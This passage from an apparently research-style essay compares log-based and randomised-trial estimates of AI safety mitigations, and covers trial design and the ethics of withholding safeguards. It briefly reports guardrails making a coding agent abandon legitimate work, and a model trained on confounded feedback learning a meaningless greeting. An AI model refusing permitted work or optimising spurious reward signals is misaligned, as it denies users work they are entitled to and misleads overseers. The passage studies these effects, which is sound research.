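The summarisation benchmark uses 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarisation systems. A language model judged one summary for each article and system on faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four types of user weighted these qualities differently. The researchers measured regret, the average loss in score from recommending the system that a method predicts is best instead of the one that is actually best. They varied the strength of the confounding, the size of the log, the size of the experiment and the scoring rule, and ran each of the 48 resulting settings 30 times.

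| Method | Average rank | Settings in the top three | Excess regret over the best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooling | 2.04 | 43 | 4.8% |
| Log only | 2.83 | 32 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | 2.90 | 32 | 8.8% |
| Grounded correction | 3.21 | 26 | 7.9% |
| Residual pooling | 4.40 | 9 | 24.0% |
| Representation | 5.62 | 2 | 77.6% |

The researchers constructed both the log and the experiment by resampling the same stored summaries, rather than collecting them from real use. They used one rule to imitate users choosing for themselves and another to imitate random assignment. The benchmark can therefore show how the methods compare when the confounding has this form, but not whether a real deployment log meets the assumptions.

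The confounding may also have been mild, which could explain why using the log alone came second. The user types differ only in how they weight the same four qualities, so a summary that suits one type often suits the others. In the invented population, by contrast, risky accounts cause harm four times as often as others after the same response.

Randomised outcomes were far more useful than logged ones. With 20,000 logged outcomes and the simpler scoring rule, pooling had a regret of 0.0120, while the experiment-only method reached 0.0118 with 200 randomised outcomes. However, small differences in these results mean little. With 20 randomised outcomes, the experiment-only method had a regret of 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in those with a large one, even though it does not use the log.

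The coding benchmark used real software issues and one stored patch per issue from each coding agent. The researchers varied how much of the score came from fixing the issue and how much from other qualities, such as the patch's size. The representation method was best when the score ignored whether the patch fixed the issue and simply added up the other qualities. Its regret was then 0.0039 lower than that of the best main alternative, but it was 0.0415 higher when fixing the issue counted fully.

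The reason is that its numerical summary came from patch statistics, which explained 35% of the variation in the first score and 8% in the second. A safety team could make the same mistake by compressing conversations into features that predict user ratings, then using those features to study harm.

### When the doubly robust correction helped

Jin and Syrgkanis also estimated each system's average score using the experiment's known assignment probabilities, with and without the doubly robust correction from augmented inverse-probability weighting. The table gives the root mean squared error in the summarisation benchmark with 20,000 logged outcomes.

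| Randomised outcomes | Log only | Log only, corrected | Experiment only | Experiment only, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0479 | 0.0459 | 0.1092 | 0.2495 |
| 200 | 0.0479 | 0.0410 | 0.0809 | 0.1528 |
| 800 | 0.0479 | 0.0310 | 0.0604 | 0.0798 |

The correction helped the log-only model because that model had a bias to remove. It more than doubled the error of the experiment-only model with 100 outcomes, because the correction for each of the 20 systems averaged only about five noisy prediction errors. It made the pooled estimates worse with 100 or 200 outcomes and better with 800.

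The correction helped more in a separate simulation with strong self-selection and a deliberately poor outcome model, where it reduced the error from 0.0663 to 0.0154 with 3,200 randomised outcomes. A mitigation trial has two arms instead of 20, so the same number of outcomes would give a less noisy correction.

That advantage is much smaller when the harm is rare. Every record in the benchmark is informative because every summary has a score. But if one account in 10,000 leads to serious harm, a trial with 800 accounts has a 92% chance of containing no harmful cases. Replay can still show how the mitigation changes the model's replies, but a trial without harmful cases could not show how those replies affect serious harm.

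*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) explains why confounding can return if a provider tries to avoid this limit by having language models play the users too. A model playing a user has to infer whatever the instructions leave out, and the treatment can change what it infers. For example, a model told that a strict safety prompt is on might play a riskier user. Assigning the prompt at random does not solve this, because the simulated user changes with the assignment.

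### How estimates from logs compare with trials

The best evidence on how much to trust a log comes from platforms that ran a trial and also analysed observational data on the same question. The observational estimates range from almost matching the trial results to missing them by many times the size of the effect.

Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, had the most success. They studied whether seeing a friend share a link on Facebook makes people share it themselves. For a small, random share of pairs of users and links, Facebook withheld the friend's post and recorded that it would otherwise have appeared. The experiment contained 220 million observations, and the researchers added 677 million from people who, in their ordinary use of Facebook, had not seen a friend share the link.

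In the experiment, exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The unadjusted observational estimate was 28.5 times, an overestimate of 320%. Adjusting for age and gender left an overestimate of 231%. Adding one variable, how often the person had recently shared links from the same website, reduced the overestimate to 31%. With 3,719 variables, most of them counts of past sharing from other websites, the estimate was 7.4 times, statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result.

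An account's record of similar past behaviour may therefore be the most useful thing to log. But Eckles and Bakshy warn that adjusting for past behaviour may work less well for rare or new behaviours, and serious misuse is rare for most accounts.

Advertising studies have been much less successful. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) tested observational methods against field experiments in 15 Facebook campaigns with 500 million observations. In half the studies, the observational estimates of the increase in purchases were off by a factor of three. Most errors were overestimates, but some were large underestimates. The researchers also simulated the missing variable that would remove the bias, and in some studies it would have needed more explanatory power than all the logged variables together.

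The later study of 663 experiments, described at the start, used more data and more flexible models. In its published version, Gordon and colleagues report a median error of 62 percentage points for late outcomes such as purchases, when the median true increase was 6%. For early outcomes such as page views, the median error was 115 percentage points and the median true increase was 28%.

The errors tended to be smaller for campaigns meant to find new customers than for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Gordon and colleagues suspect that the narrower targeting adds confounding. A mitigation aimed at accounts with a history of violations could cause the same problem.

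A Windows feature is a closer parallel to a mitigation that users switch on themselves. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, compared two groups of devices over the same two weeks in December 2022. In one group, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6% of devices. In the other, users had chosen to switch it on for 4.5% of devices.

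Careful adjustment recovered the experimental result for a general measure of device performance. For the outcome the feature targeted, even the best methods estimated a 54% fall when the true fall was 43%. The logged variables explained almost none of the variation in that outcome, a warning that important confounders might be missing.

A standard sensitivity analysis gave no such warning, because it tested whether a plausible hidden factor could reduce the effect to zero, and the effect was too large for that. Young and Dillon recommend also testing against other values, such as the cost of the treatment. They also found that doubly robust estimates could be as biased as a plain comparison when they skipped tuning the machine-learning models to the data.

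For chatbots, the closest parallel is the pair of ChatGPT studies by Phang and colleagues, though they did not set out to test estimates from logs. In both the platform data and the randomised trial, very heavy use was correlated with more signs of emotional dependence. The trial randomised the model and the instructions for using it, but participants largely decided how much they used it. People who were becoming dependent may have used it more, so the correlation can be confounded even within a randomised trial and does not show that heavy use causes dependence.

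### Logged feedback as training data

Confounding can do further damage if a company trains a model on the outcomes in its logs. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) demonstrated this with answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Answers posted on Mondays received higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added the phrase "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the edited answers.

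A model trained only to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its replies, close to the one-in-seven share in the data. A model also trained to prefer the higher-scoring answers used it in 21.2%. The extra training taught the model to use the greeting more often, although it did not improve the answers.

The same could happen with a mitigation. If operators use a strict prompt mainly for risky accounts, the prompt's wording will appear more often in conversations that end in harm. A model trained to avoid whatever precedes harm could learn to avoid that cautious wording. Loghmani proposes subtracting the influence of known confounders from the score before training, which improved results in simulations. This requires the confounders to be in the data. To correct for hidden confounders, the company would need outcomes from randomised comparisons.

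### Designs for small trials

In a holdout, the provider gives the mitigation to everyone except a small random group. This leaves fewer accounts unprotected than a trial with equal arms, because the large protected group adds almost no noise to the estimate. In the invented population, withholding the prompt from about 550 accounts would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect, if many thousands of others had it. With equal arms, the provider would have to withhold it from 1,000 accounts for the same chance.

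To test a filter, the provider should run the classifier in both arms and record which messages it flags, even when the filter does not act. Facebook recorded withheld posts in the same way. The provider can then see what happens after flagged messages get through, which ordinary logs do not record.

Comparing only flagged messages also makes the trial much smaller. Suppose the filter flags 2% of messages and reduces the share of those followed by harm from 5% to 3%, while harm follows 1% of unflagged messages. Comparing flagged messages would take about 1,500 in each arm, drawn from roughly 150,000 messages. Comparing all messages would take about a million in each arm.

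If operators control the mitigation, the provider can randomise the default and leave the choice to them. Nobody loses access, but the trial measures the effect only on accounts whose setting depends on the default, and it needs many more accounts, as explained in the earlier discussion of instruments. Alternatively, the provider can switch the mitigation on for a random sample of operators who have not chosen it, as Microsoft did. This measures the effect on that group, which is useful to a provider considering making the mitigation compulsory.

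Randomising operators instead of accounts requires a larger trial. With 50 accounts per operator and a correlation of 0.1 between accounts of the same operator, the trial needs 11,800 accounts, or 236 operators, instead of 2,000 accounts. A provider with only a few dozen operators would do better to randomise accounts within each operator's product, if the operators agree.

For the router described earlier, which acts on distress scores of at least 0.7, the provider can give each account a threshold drawn uniformly at random between 0.6 and 0.8. The router still acts on every message above 0.8. A message that scores 0.65 has a 25% chance of being routed, so the analyst weights routed messages at that score by 4 and unrouted ones by 1.33. Adjusting for the score is now valid for all scores between 0.6 and 0.8, whereas the fixed threshold allowed a comparison only at 0.7.

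Each account should keep the same threshold during the trial. If the software drew a new one for every message, a user could resend a request until it got through. Follow-up should start at the account's first message with a score in the band, because the threshold makes no difference before then.

### Whether to withhold a mitigation

The main objection to a holdout is that it exposes people to harm that the provider expects the mitigation to prevent. Suppose serious harm follows one account in 10,000 without the mitigation, and the mitigation prevents a fifth of these cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, the provider would have to withhold the mitigation from about two million accounts, even with a much larger protected group. Serious harm would follow about 200 of those two million accounts, and the mitigation would have prevented about 40 of these cases.

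Consent addresses only part of this objection. Phang and colleagues studied volunteers and obtained approval for their trial from an institutional review board, a committee that assesses research on people. A misuse trial could get consent from its users but not from the people those users might defraud or injure. Asking for consent may also exclude the users who matter most, because someone planning a crime is unlikely to volunteer for such a study.

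The first reason to run a trial is that the mitigation may not work or may cause harm. In the coding-agent experiment described earlier, guardrails sometimes made the agent abandon legitimate work. A strict filter may also turn away people who need medical or crisis information. If a provider gives an untested mitigation to everyone, it exposes everyone to these harms and may never find out about them. It may also neglect a better safeguard because it believes the current one is enough.

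Medical researchers often justify trials by equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which arm will do better. This is a reasonable standard for mitigations too, but the provider should apply it to the specific group being randomised. Experts may be sure that a router helps people with a distress score of 0.95 but unsure whether it helps those at 0.65. If the provider randomises thresholds only between 0.6 and 0.8, everyone at 0.95 is still routed, and chance affects only people with scores in that range.

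The objection's strength also depends on what people would have had without the trial. A holdout takes protection away from some users if the provider already protects everyone, but if many operators leave a safeguard off, switching it on for a random half of them leaves nobody less protected than before. The same is true when a provider can introduce a new safeguard only gradually and randomises who receives it first, as long as the trial doesn't delay the rollout.

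A short holdout seems justified when the harm is mild or easy to reverse, such as a user spending longer on an app than intended, and there is real doubt about the safeguard's benefit. A provider should not remove a safeguard against suicide, serious violence or help with weapons if it has good reason to believe the safeguard works. It can still compare two versions of the safeguard if experts have no good reason to think either is less safe. In any trial with a risk of serious harm, people outside the product team should review the results during the trial and have the authority to stop it under rules set in advance.
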